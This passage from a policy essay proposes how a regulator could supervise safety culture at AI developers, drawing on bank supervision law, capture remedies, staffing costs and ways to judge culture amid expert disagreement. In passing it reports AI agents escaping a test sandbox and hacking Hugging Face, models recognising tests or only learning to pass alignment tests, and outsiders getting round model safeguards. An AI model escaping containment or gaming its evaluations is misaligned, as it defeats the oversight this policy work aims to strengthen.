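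Other commenters argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that nobody had demonstrated the link and that their own experience was different. Advocates of culture supervision for AI should expect the same reply. But Silicon Valley Bank's changes to its model assumptions were a sign of how its managers treated bad news, and they were visible before the losses were. An examiner who had to prove material financial harm before objecting might well have said nothing.

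The rule may not last. In a comment letter on the proposal, Sufranski argued that the agencies were unlawfully closing off enforcement powers that Congress had granted. After *Loper Bright*, a judge considering that argument would owe the narrow definition no more deference than a broad one.

### Prudence without settled standards

AI developers have not agreed on how long to test a model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, or what result should stop a release. A "generally accepted" standard might therefore mean whatever four or five rival developers happen to be doing. If they all halved their testing in the same year, the shorter tests would become the standard.

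Courts can find a practice careless even when it is common throughout an industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug operator responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although few operators supplied them at the time. The bank agencies likewise reserve the right to find a widespread practice imprudent, according to the Federal Register. They also accept that a bank need not match the best practice examiners have seen elsewhere.

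An AI statute should include both points. If every good idea became compulsory, a developer that invented a costly safeguard would raise its own legal obligations and those of its rivals, so it might prefer not to try.

The Adams decision offers a way to deal with new practices. The OCC held that supervisors need not wait for formal guidance about a novel practice if they can show that it departs from some more general standard. They do have to say what that standard is. General standards about how organisations should take dangerous decisions are older and more widely accepted than any standard about AI models:

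- Write the test plan before the launch date starts to press, and record who changed it and why.
- Give the final judgement on test results to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.
- Answer a written safety objection in writing.
- Do not punish people for bringing bad news.

People in aviation, nuclear power and drug testing have long worked with versions of all four, and two researchers who disagree about whether a model is dangerous could accept them. An examiner would still need a way to judge a developer when the dispute is about the technology itself.

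### Harm to people outside the company

If a model helps someone attack a hospital network, the patients suffer most, and the developer may lose little. A statute that copied Horne's list of victims would let supervisors protect the developer's shareholders but not the patients. Under the *Gulf Federal* test, supervisors would also have to show a threat to the company's finances, and a company with billions of dollars in revenue can survive many accidents.

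Bank regulators heard a version of this objection from a commenter, who pointed out that a large bank can spread a problem without suffering much from it. The agencies answered that risk to the financial system is a separate concept from the safety of one bank. In AI, harm to others is the main reason for supervision, so the statute has to name it. The statute could borrow a threshold from California's SB 53, which treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

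The word "likely" would restrict an AI supervisor even more. Suppose that shortened tests raise the chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths rises from one to ten, but the accident is still unlikely, so a supervisor bound by the 2026 wording could not act. Commenters warned the bank agencies that the word would exclude improbable disasters, but the agencies kept it. That choice is easier to defend in banking, where an insurance fund repays most depositors after a failure.

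Horne's phrase "abnormal risk" suits AI better because a risk can be abnormal by comparison with the developer's own practice. Nobody could prove the probabilities in this example, but an examiner could show which of its usual tests the developer dropped and what those tests had caught in earlier models.

An outsider can imagine almost any decision at an AI developer contributing to a disaster. If even a remote chance of catastrophe counts as harm, the harm element excludes very little, so the imprudence element has to limit the supervisor's discretion. Writing down some standards of prudence early is therefore important, even if they cover only how decisions are made.

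### Fair notice

American courts will not let an agency punish people who could not have known that their conduct was forbidden. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had not warned them beforehand that a fleeting expletive or a moment of nudity could count as indecent. A developer fined for an "unsafe practice" that no official had ever described would make the same argument and have a good chance of winning.

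Section 1818 reduces this problem by separating orders from fines. An order to stop applies to future conduct, so the bank learns what it must change before it can be fined for disobeying. The agency can fine a bank for an unsafe practice alone only if the bank acted recklessly or knowingly and the conduct also meets a further test, such as forming part of a pattern or causing more than a minimal loss. An AI statute could copy this separation, replacing financial loss with danger to the public.

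Supervisors can also give notice case by case. Under the 2026 rule, bank examiners must base their findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and explain that basis to the bank. The same requirement would be good discipline for findings about safety culture. An AI regulator could also answer questions in advance. For example, a developer could ask whether supervisors would object to its replacing one kind of test with another, and rely on the answer.

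### Four ways to write the duty

Legislatures can choose anything between a broad principle, such as "models should be safe", and a detailed rule that prescribes a test. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) weigh the two in *From Principles to Rules*. Companies know what a specific rule requires, and regulators can enforce it cheaply, but it goes out of date and encourages box-ticking. A principle is more adaptable and suits a regulator that is unsure which behaviour would improve safety, but it costs more to enforce and leaves companies less certain of what is required.

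"From Principles to Rules" recommends starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, urgently building up the regulator, and moving towards rules over time. It suggests considering a heavier use of rules if the assumptions behind this advice turn out to be wrong. One assumption is that developers can handle uncertainty, which is plausible for a company with a large legal department. Another is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is only true of a regulator with enough competent staff, and New York's office has barely begun to hire. If a legislature gave such an office only a principle to enforce, the law would create uncertainty for companies while providing little supervision.

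A general clause would be closest to the banking phrase "unsafe or unsound practice". It might prohibit "conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent AI development which, if continued, would create an abnormal risk of serious harm to the public". It would cover evasions that nobody foresaw, but a developer could spend years disputing what the accepted standards are.

A developer with a legal duty to follow its own safety framework knows what the law requires, because it wrote the framework. California can already fine a large developer that breaks its framework. But the developer that promises most is the easiest to punish, so over time developers' lawyers will probably replace specific terms such as "eight weeks" with vague ones such as "appropriate". The statute could slow this by requiring developers to give notice before they weaken their frameworks, and by forbidding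 them to do so in the months before a launch.

Periodically updated minimum standards hold every developer to the same requirements. Congress ordered something similar for banks after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Tarullo notes that it let the agencies issue their standards, on matters such as internal controls and pay, as either regulations or guidelines. The choice matters because under the 2026 rule, a bank that misses the agencies' safety guidelines has not broken the law. The bank agencies also took ten months to finalize their proposed definition of one phrase, which is too slow for AI research. The binding standards should therefore cover matters that change slowly, such as who must approve a shortened test plan. The regulator can put technical advice in guidance, which it can revise faster.

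A list of prohibited practices is the easiest to enforce. It could include hiding test results from the board, punishing someone for speaking to an examiner, and switching off monitoring of AI agents to save time. But companies may treat anything missing from the list as permitted, so legislators should state in the statute that the list is incomplete.

These drafts work best together. The general clause should be the basis for orders to correct a practice, and the prohibited list should be the basis for immediate fines. The minimum standards and the company's own framework can serve as evidence of what prudent developers do.

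The legislature also needs a way to turn a finding about culture into an enforceable order. The statute for housing-finance companies, as printed by FindLaw, lets the regulator deem a company to be engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice if it receives a poor rating for management and does not correct the deficiency. An AI statute could treat an uncorrected finding about governance the same way. The company would first receive a specific complaint and time to respond, which would also give it fair notice. Under the 2026 bank rule, by contrast, a bank's failure to correct a finding is not by itself an unsafe practice.

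### A developer that halves its testing time

Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of safety tests for a new model. In the second week a rival announces a similar product, and the head of product cuts the tests to four weeks. The company promised "rigorous testing before release" in its framework without saying how long, and no law sets a minimum. To save time, the team keeps the quick automated tests but drops the sessions in which security experts spend days trying to get the model to plan an attack. The head of testing objects by email and gets no reply. Supervisors find out two weeks before the launch.

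| Wording of the duty | What the supervisors must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 bank definition | Likely material harm to the developer's finances | No case; at most an observation |
| General clause for AI | Imprudent conduct and an abnormal risk to the public | A good case for a correction order, which the company can contest |
| Duty to follow own framework | A broken promise | Weak, because four weeks might be "rigorous" |
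| Minimum standards | A breach of the current text | A breach if changes to a test plan need written reasons and independent approval |
| Prohibited list | Conduct on the list | No breach |

Under the general clause, the supervisors would argue that a prudent developer does not drop a planned safety check for commercial reasons without recording why the remaining tests are enough, and does not leave its head of testing's written objection unanswered. They should avoid arguing that eight weeks is the right length, because they could not prove it. To show abnormal risk, they would point to the expert sessions for the previous two models, each of which found a way round the safeguards that the automated tests had missed. If the company dropped checks in this way at every launch, it would sooner or later release a model with a serious flaw.

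The company might reply that its automated tests have improved. If the head of testing had run the new tests on an older model, confirmed that they found the flaws the experts had found, and recorded this, halving the time would be sensible and the supervisors should not intervene. A rule requiring eight weeks would have forbidden it. But if the company gives this explanation only when asked, the supervisors should find out whether anyone believed it when the head of product changed the plan.

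Even with a good case, the supervisors might be too late for this launch. If the regulator copied the ordinary procedure in section 1818, the hearing would normally come at least 30 days after the charges, and a contested order would take effect 30 days after that. By then the model would have been on sale for more than six weeks. Bank regulators can issue a temporary order when waiting would be dangerous, but the statute ties that power mainly to insolvency, heavy losses and the interests of depositors. An AI version would need to cover danger to the public and let the regulator delay a launch for a few weeks while it hears both sides.

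## Staffing the supervisor and keeping it independent

A company that halves its safety tests may have a good technical reason. Supervisors need technical expertise to judge that reason rather than accept or reject it blindly, but they may have gained that expertise while working at the same company. An AI regulator therefore needs people from several professions, and rules that stop the companies and the government from steering them.

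### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose supervisors sit in on a meeting about whether to release a model. A junior researcher says the model may have recognised one of the tests. A senior colleague replies that the team has dealt with it, and nobody mentions it again.

An AI researcher on the supervisor's team could judge whether the senior colleague's reply was plausible, for instance by asking whether anyone had rerun the test disguised as ordinary work. But researchers tend to treat a disagreement as a technical problem. After deciding that the senior colleague was probably right, the supervisor's researcher might not notice that the junior researcher said nothing for the rest of the meeting.

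An organisational psychologist would notice a junior researcher's silence, and could design interviews and a survey to find out how often junior staff go quiet. An ethnographer, who studies a group by spending long periods with its members, might learn after some weeks that junior staff share their doubts in a private chat and rarely raise them in meetings. Neither could tell from the silence alone whether the researcher was afraid or had heard a good answer.

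Examiners with experience of banks or nuclear plants know which document to request next and how to write a finding that survives an appeal. Without AI specialists, they might confirm that a company has a procedure for models that recognise when they are being tested, but not check whether it works. A contributor to Starling Insights complains that agencies leave inspectors to judge management and culture by gut feeling, and wants training to cover culture from the first day.

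The team also needs security staff, because its notes on this meeting would describe a weakness in the testing of an unreleased model. The security staff would vet recruits and control who can open the notes, but they would probably forbid note-taking if they ran the team.

### What governments can hire now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can recruit AI researchers. The technology ministry, DSIT, reports in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. AISI says its leaders have included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Much of its work is testing models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking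 in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

Most AISI offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to the job advert *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. The institute pays more than ordinary civil service rates by adding a technical allowance. At the lowest level in the advert, the base salary is £39,850 and the allowance is £25,150 to £35,150. Leading developers pay experienced researchers several times the top of AISI's range, often largely in shares.

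AISI makes up some of the difference with other attractions. Its *Careers* page advertises early access to models, influence on policy, freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish. A supervisor could offer an even closer view of the companies, but its staff could publish very little of what they learned because most of it would be confidential.

Keeping staff is also difficult. An older AISI advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, asked for applicants who could stay at least 24 months, which is about how long an examiner might take to know a developer well. The institute's website named Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist earlier this year, but its careers page lists him as the former chief scientist. Security vetting also rules out some recruits. The highest British clearance usually requires ten years of recent residence in the UK.

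The American institute, CAISI, has a much smaller budget. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts it at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. At the $400,000 a person assumed in the earlier estimates of the levy, $15 million would pay for fewer than 40 people, with nothing left for computing. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that included lawyers, economists and administrative assistants.

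To supervise culture at five developers with four AI researchers on each team, the regulator would need only 20 researchers, about a fifth of the technical staff that AISI already has. It could afford to pay them well from the levy if the law allowed it. Congress lets the bank agencies set their own pay outside the ordinary federal scales, and Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

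### How banks capture their supervisors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the OCC's supervision of large banks in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). The report defines regulatory capture as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense because of the interested parties' actions. Examiners can be captured without bribery if they hope for a job at the bank, depend on it for information, or come to share its outlook after years of contact. Regulators funded by industry fees may also be reluctant to upset the industry.

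The OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks. From 2015 to 2017, 86 people leaving the agency for banks and similar firms filled in a questionnaire about their new jobs, and 59 of them had heard about the job through personal connections or an approach from someone at the bank. If an examiner joins a bank they recently examined, a colleague is supposed to reread the examiner's work for signs of favour. The OCC did 16 of these reviews and referred one case to investigators, but it skipped three that it apparently should have done. Such a review is also unlikely to catch an examiner who chose not to look at something.

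The OCC's largest weakness was its record-keeping. It did not require examination teams to record the internal discussions that led to important decisions, such as whether to issue a finding, and it required them to delete drafts of key documents. An examiner would question an AI developer that deleted the drafts of its risk reports.

The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations and agreed with one, but it has since carried out seven, according to GAO. Examiners must now write down why a proposed finding did not reach the bank. The OCC still does not track informal recommendations. That would be a significant gap in culture supervision, because much of the useful advice would probably be informal.

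The other open recommendation is to check for conflicts of interest when choosing an examination team. The Federal Reserve's system alerts examination schedulers to conflicts, while the OCC relied on employees to disclose them. In October 2024 the OCC said its own system was delayed. The FDIC had a similar gap in 2020 because it did not collect information on where departing examiners were going, according to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020).

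### Remedies in a small industry

The OCC moves the lead examiner of each large bank to another bank every five years. Other team leaders must rotate every ten years, but they can do so by taking on a different subject at the same bank. Senior examiners may not accept pay from a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the agency. Wills lists further remedies, including reviews by other supervisors, moving work out of the bank's offices, and assigning someone to argue against the team's view.

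With only five developers to supervise, a regulator that rotates its staff can run out of teams to move them to. A researcher who has worked at two of the developers and whose partner works at a third could join only two of the regulator's teams. If staff move every four years, she would have no team left to join after eight years.

Shares create a similar problem. A recruit from Anthropic who kept her Anthropic shares could gain when the regulator delayed a launch by OpenAI, even if she stayed off the team supervising Anthropic. She should therefore have to sell her shares in every developer before starting.

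Cooling-off periods restrict an AI regulator's staff more than bank examiners. An examiner barred by law from one bank for a year can apply to hundreds of others, but a researcher barred from five developers for two years would lose most of the employers who want her skills. GAO warns that strict limits on careers and investments reduce the pool of talent. A reasonable compromise would be to bar only team leaders and the people who sign findings from joining any developer for two years, and to keep paying them during the ban. Everyone else would be barred for one year from joining the developer they had supervised.

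Friendships are harder to regulate. A rule could require staff to disclose close friends at a developer and to avoid interviewing them, but most experienced AI researchers would have a friend to disclose at every company. METR's critics have emphasized such ties, and researchers would still have them after joining a government regulator.

However, much of culture supervision does not require a background in AI. A psychologist who has studied operating theatres, or an examiner from a nuclear regulator, has probably never worked with anyone at a developer and has no prospect of a large salary there. The regulator should choose its team leaders from this group and give them the final decision on whether to issue a finding. The AI researchers would advise in writing on whether the technical explanation was sound.

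Outside reviewers also need less knowledge of AI than one might expect. If a supervisory team drafted a finding that a company's staff were afraid to object, then dropped the finding, a reviewer from aviation could read the file and ask why. In 2013 the OCC commissioned international reviewers to examine its supervision of large and midsize banks, and three years later it said it had addressed all their recommendations.

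Moving the team out of the company's offices would reduce the social pull, but the team would lose the casual conversations that make an office there worthwhile. The OCC planned to move its staff out of large banks to reduce this pull but dropped the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. An AI team could spend three days a week at the developer and the other two at the regulator, where it would discuss and write up its findings.

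There is little proof that the banking remedies reduce capture. GAO checked whether the OCC had sensible policies and followed them, which is easier than finding out whether examiners had become less lenient. Some leniency also has causes other than industry influence. *Not Only a Corporate Matter* (Winokur, 2026) quotes former Treasury secretary Janet Yellen, who said the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank described a culture in which supervisors needed too much proof before they could escalate a concern. Elizabeth McCaul, formerly of the ECB's supervisory board, blames hesitation, which she says sometimes comes partly from fear of a legal challenge. A regulator that wants its examiners to speak up has to back them when a company complains.

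### Pressure from government

Politicians often have reasons to want a bank left alone. It may employ their voters or give to their campaigns, and the losses from bad loans usually appear years later. In 1987 five US senators who had received political donations from Charles Keating met regulators examining his company's savings and loan association, Lincoln. Lincoln failed two years later, costing taxpayers about $3 billion.

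Bank supervisors have some legal protection from political interference. The Comptroller of the Currency has a five-year term, and although the OCC is part of the Treasury, the law forbids the Treasury secretary to intervene in cases before it. Fees from banks fund the OCC, so Congress can't punish it for an unpopular finding by cutting its annual budget. Relying on fees also makes the OCC more dependent on the industry, which is one reason for the law to fix in advance a levy on AI companies to fund their regulator.

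Governments have even more reasons to interfere with AI developers. They buy the models for their armed forces, compete with other countries, and hope that AI will bring economic growth. Neither Britain's AISI nor CAISI is independent of ministers. AISI is part of DSIT, and CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also controls exports. In October the British Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a separate state biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in free use of AI models. That may be a good deal for the laboratory, but a minister might bring it up with a supervisor who is about to criticise either company.

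The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows how far such conflicts can escalate. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about the result. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic has asked the full court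 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The government has also suspended a model without explaining why. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that effectively cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Sexton, another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but got very different treatment. The administration eventually lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining its decision or what had changed to make the model safe.

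Americans for Responsible Innovation alleges more broadly that officials regularly block releases this way, but the directive is better evidence because the group's blueprint doesn't list the cases. Officials may have had good security reasons for the directive that they could not publish, but Anthropic and its rivals could not tell from it what they should do differently.

The prospect of government pressure would damage culture supervision even if no official ever misused a finding. Suppose examiners report that staff at a developer are afraid to raise concerns. Officials could use the report to justify a punishment they already wanted, or ask the supervisor to tone it down if they favour the company. Staff who expect either will be less candid in interviews.

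### Safeguards for the supervisor and the companies

The law could put the regulator under a board whose members serve overlapping terms of six or seven years, and let the government dismiss them only for stated reasons such as misconduct. A single head with a fixed term would decide faster but be easier to pressure. In the United States these protections might not last, because the Supreme Court has been sympathetic to presidents who want to dismiss agency heads, although it has treated the Federal Reserve as a special case.

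The statute should also forbid ministers from giving instructions about a particular company. GAO recommends that supervisors record their contacts with the industry, and an AI supervisor should record calls from politicians in the same way. It should not share interview notes with officials who buy AI for the government, including those at the Pentagon.

The supervisor should give written reasons for any order that delays or stops a model, and publish a version without the sensitive details. It should also explain why it lifts an order, so that other developers can see what solved the problem. A developer could appeal to officials outside the examination team, who would have to answer within days if a launch was waiting.

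Examiners also need a way to appeal. The OCC lets staff who disagree with their team leaders take a concern to its ombudsman, who can start an independent investigation. The OCC forbids retaliation, but the process is not anonymous, so an examiner who uses it has to trust the agency, much as a developer's staff have to trust their employer.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would let a few senior officials halt a model immediately in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it, and would then lapse after a fixed period if the court had not ruled. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. This is a good design for a model that is attacking hospitals, but a finding that staff are afraid to object will rarely meet that test. For such findings, the supervisor would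 need its ordinary correction orders, with judicial review afterwards.

The Pentagon case suggests that courts should not be the only safeguard. CNBC was already describing Anthropic as blacklisted at the start of May, according to Sexton's notes, but the rulings did not come until August and September. A developer that had to wait that long for a ruling on a blocked release would have lost most of the model's commercial value.

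These safeguards would also achieve little if officials could bypass them by using other laws. The Fable 5 directive relied on export control law, which would still apply under a new AI statute unless Congress provided otherwise. Congress should therefore require officials who want to stop a model on safety grounds to use the supervisor's procedure, with a narrow exception for exports to named countries or buyers.

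An independent regulator still needs oversight. A contributor to Starling Insights describes independence as letting supervisors do their job without interference and holding them accountable if they don't. The legislature could question the board every year and have an auditor such as the GAO inspect the regulator's files, including its reasons for dropping findings.

### A team of twelve

The table shows a possible team for one developer. The costs are invented and include pay, pensions, overheads and secure equipment. They average $400,000 a person, as in the earlier estimates of the levy.

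| Role | People | Yearly cost each | Total | Leaves the developer at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead examiner | 1 | $450,000 | $450,000 | Year 4 |
| Examiners | 3 | $350,000 | $1,050,000 | Years 2, 4 and 5 |
| AI researchers | 4 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | Years 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Organisational psychologist | 1 | $350,000 | $350,000 | Year 5 |
| Ethnographer | 1 | $350,000 | $350,000 | Year 3 |
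| Security specialist | 1 | $350,000 | $350,000 | Year 3 |
| Records analyst | 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Year 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | | **$4,800,000** | **Three people a year from year 2** |

Each replacement stays four years, so the team still replaces three people every year. Nobody spends more than five years with the same developer, the OCC's limit for its lead examiners. The psychologist stays two years longer than the ethnographer, so someone who heard the first interviews can compare them with later ones. The examiner who leaves in year 5 acts as deputy and covers the change of leader.

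The lead examiner comes from outside AI. At most two of the four researchers have worked at a frontier developer, and none has worked at the company the team supervises. Every three months, a different member of the team writes a page arguing that the company's culture is worse than the team believes. Every two years, reviewers from another team and from a nuclear regulator read a sample of the findings the team dropped.

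Higher pay for the researchers would be affordable. If each cost $1 million a year, the team's budget would rise to $6.8 million, or about 0.14 per cent of a developer's budget of $5 billion. Politicians might find it harder to defend paying a civil servant more than the head of government.

Recruitment would probably remain the weak point. If the researchers on all five teams stayed three years on average, the regulator would have to replace six or seven of them a year. It could hire some straight from doctoral programmes and train them alongside the examiners, but after two years they would understand both the technology and the regulator, and developers would have strong reason to hire them.

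## Judging safety culture when experts disagree on what is safe

The four AI researchers on a supervisory team may disagree about how dangerous a developer's models are, and hiring more researchers would not settle the disagreement. Bank examiners seldom have this problem, because they have learned from decades of defaults which kinds of loan go bad.

AI researchers disagree about how large the danger is and how to measure it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Others, such as Ziegler's team at XBOW, are not convinced that the danger is close.

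New evidence doesn't necessarily bring the two sides together. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* thought the attack was loud and used old techniques, and that ordinary defences should have stopped it. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also found and used several previously unknown flaws. This weakens the sceptics' case, but people can still disagree about what the incident implies for future models.

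Culture supervisors cannot wait for experts to agree. They could ask whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether that framework is good enough, whether the company can support specific safety claims with evidence, and whether its people have good decision-making habits. Some of these questions depend on the technical dispute much more than others.

### Checking a developer against its own framework

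Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this check compliance assurance and treats it as a technical comparison with a fixed, published text. Examiners list the company's promises and determine whether it kept each one. They need to test models and also examine the company, because a test can reveal that a model reached a dangerous level of ability and the company did nothing about it, while an examination can reveal that the company never ran the test.

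Examiners don't have to take sides in the dispute over risk if they hold a company to the standard it chose. This works well for a promise such as "we will test every model before staff use it", but less well for the thresholds that matter most. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models involved had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was conducting a review. To reach that level, a model has to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and an expert told Fortune it was unclear whether the flaws in this incident met that requirement.

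A vague threshold can still be useful to a culture examiner, who would ask who at OpenAI decided what "all severity levels" meant, and when. If they had agreed on a meaning before the incident, they would have found it harder to choose a convenient one afterwards. If nobody had discussed it, the examiner would have learned that staff had not expected to use the threshold.

The main weakness of the compliance check is that it flatters a company that promised little.

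### Deciding whether the framework is good enough

In the same blueprint, adequacy assurance means comparing a framework with minimum federal standards. The regulator would set standards for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but could never accept a lower safety margin.

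A regulator can write a reasonable standard for biological weapons by consulting people who know how such weapons are made. But experts have not agreed on a test for whether a model might escape human control, so a minimum standard for that risk would impose whichever test the regulator's own researchers preferred. If that test later turned out to measure very little, officials would be in the awkward position of arguing that dropping it did not reduce the safety margin.

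Under the blueprint, a developer should halt development or deployment while people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. That is sensible for a narrow question that an experiment could answer within a week. As a general rule, it could damage safety culture, because managers would have a strong reason to discourage written doubts if any one of them might stop a project worth billions of dollars. A time limit would be better. For example, a written objection could delay a launch for up to ten days, during which somebody outside the project would have to answer it.

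Culture supervisors can contribute evidence about how a company chose its safeguards, but they should leave the regulator's model testers and its board to judge whether those safeguards are adequate. A finding that employees are afraid to object will be much harder to defend if it also depends on a contested view of what the models can do.

### Claims that evidence could refute

A developer could also write what engineers call a safety case, in which it explains, claim by claim, why it believes a model is safe and gives evidence for each claim. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, doubts that AI companies are ready for this. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests,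 but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra finds the companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence.

This criticism is strongest against broad claims such as "the risk from this model is low". METR's reviewers had the same difficulty with Anthropic's risk report. Narrow claims are easier to test, although a company can still get them wrong. OpenAI ran its agents in closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws to get out.

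In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent online. If an examiner had asked the company in June to defend the claim that its agents could not get online, it would probably have produced its validation tests, which might have looked convincing. It would have been better to ask whether anyone had seen an agent online.

For each important safety claim, supervisors should ask the developer to state what evidence would show it to be false and to name the person staff should tell if they find any. An examiner can then check whether staff know who that person is, without having to decide whether the claim is true.

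### Habits that both sides of the dispute can accept

In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, said that in a bank with a sound risk culture, people recognise, assess, escalate and address emerging risks in time. An AI regulator could look for much the same habits. Bad news should reach somebody who can act on it, people who object should get a reasoned reply, and the company should be prepared to stop a launch because of a test result.

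An examiner can check these habits with ordinary records. To see how bad news travels, the examiner could pick ten unusual events from the company's logs and trace how long each took to reach someone with authority to stop the work. To see how the company handles dissent, they could read one quarter's written objections and the replies. To see whether tests affect decisions, they could ask when a result last changed a launch date, and what the company would have done at its last five launches if the results had been worse.

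People can agree about most of this even if they disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. A sceptic who thinks that AI agents are ordinary software would still want the head of security to know that some of them had got online. The habits check suits the legal standard proposed earlier for the same reason.

But a candid team can still be wrong. Before 2008 many bankers sincerely believed that house prices would not fall across the whole United States at once, and more open discussion among them would not have helped much. Everyone at an AI developer might likewise believe that a model's written reasoning reveals what it intends to do. They might argue freely about everything else, answer every objection and cancel launches over bad results. If the shared belief were false, an examiner would rate the culture excellent even though the company was heading for an accident. Companies also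 tend to hire people who share their outlook and lose those who don't. Examiners should therefore ask which assumptions nobody at the company disputes, and when it last invited an outsider to challenge one.

The technical dispute also affects what people count as bad news. A researcher who regards agents as buggy software may log an agent leaving notes for other agents as a nuisance, while a colleague who fears an AI takeover would alert the chief executive immediately. An examiner who calls the first researcher's decision a failure to escalate has taken a side in the dispute. The company can reduce this problem by having people who disagree draw up a short list of events that staff must always report, whatever they think the events mean. An agent reaching the internet from a closed environment would be an obvious entry.

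Companies can also stage good habits. A manager can send a polite reply to every objection without reading it, and a company can claim that a test stopped a launch that was late anyway. Forecasts are harder to fake. Before each launch, supervisors could ask team leaders to write down how many ways around the safeguards outsiders will find in the first month, then compare the forecasts with the results. If a team's forecasts are still always too low after five or six launches, the team is overconfident, whichever experts are right about the larger danger. This method takes time, and it works only for problems that appear in ordinary use, so supervisors can't use it to score forecasts about a catastrophe that has not happened.

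Even with these limits, formal findings about culture should be based on habits. Examiners can use the other checks to decide where to look. For example, if a developer departs from its framework, the useful evidence about culture is how it made that decision and who objected.

### Research work has few fixed procedures

A bank can use the same procedure for approving office loans for years, so an examiner can learn it once and test it repeatedly. At an AI developer, researchers may replace a testing method a month after the examiner has understood it. The teams change as well. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after its leaders left. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and another safety team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after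 16 months.

Some of these changes may have been improvements, since safety staff who work alongside researchers can have more influence than a separate team that nobody consults. But an examiner who only checks whether a safety team exists will always be out of date. The examiner would do better to ask who can delay a launch this month, whom that person reports to, and whether the research staff would give the same answers.

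Much of the work also follows informal norms. Researchers settle questions in chat threads, and they often encounter things the company has no form or category for. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that agents' behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Somebody who notices such behaviour has to rely on habit and on knowing the right colleague. An examiner would learn little about this from a procedures manual, so they should spend time with the staff on call and ask them to go through the last few strange events. Informality also has advantages, because a worried researcher can walk over to the head of security. If a regulator demanded a form for every oddity, staff might report fewer of them.

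Staff at AI companies hold strong and opposing views about risk, which is unusual among bank employees. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Many of their colleagues did not sign. When an employee tells an examiner "nobody listens to us", managers may have ignored the employee, or they may have considered the concern fairly and disagreed. The examiner should ask to see the managers' reply, because the outcome alone doesn't show which happened.

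### What surveys and interviews are worth

The EU's Code of Practice commits companies to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to see that the people responsible for the gravest risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. It gives examples of the evidence that would count:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can question decisions about serious risks.
- Pay and independence discourage excessive risk-taking by the people who assess risks.
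- In anonymous surveys, staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports.
- The company reminds staff every year of its whistleblower policy.
- It does not retaliate against people who take information to the authorities.

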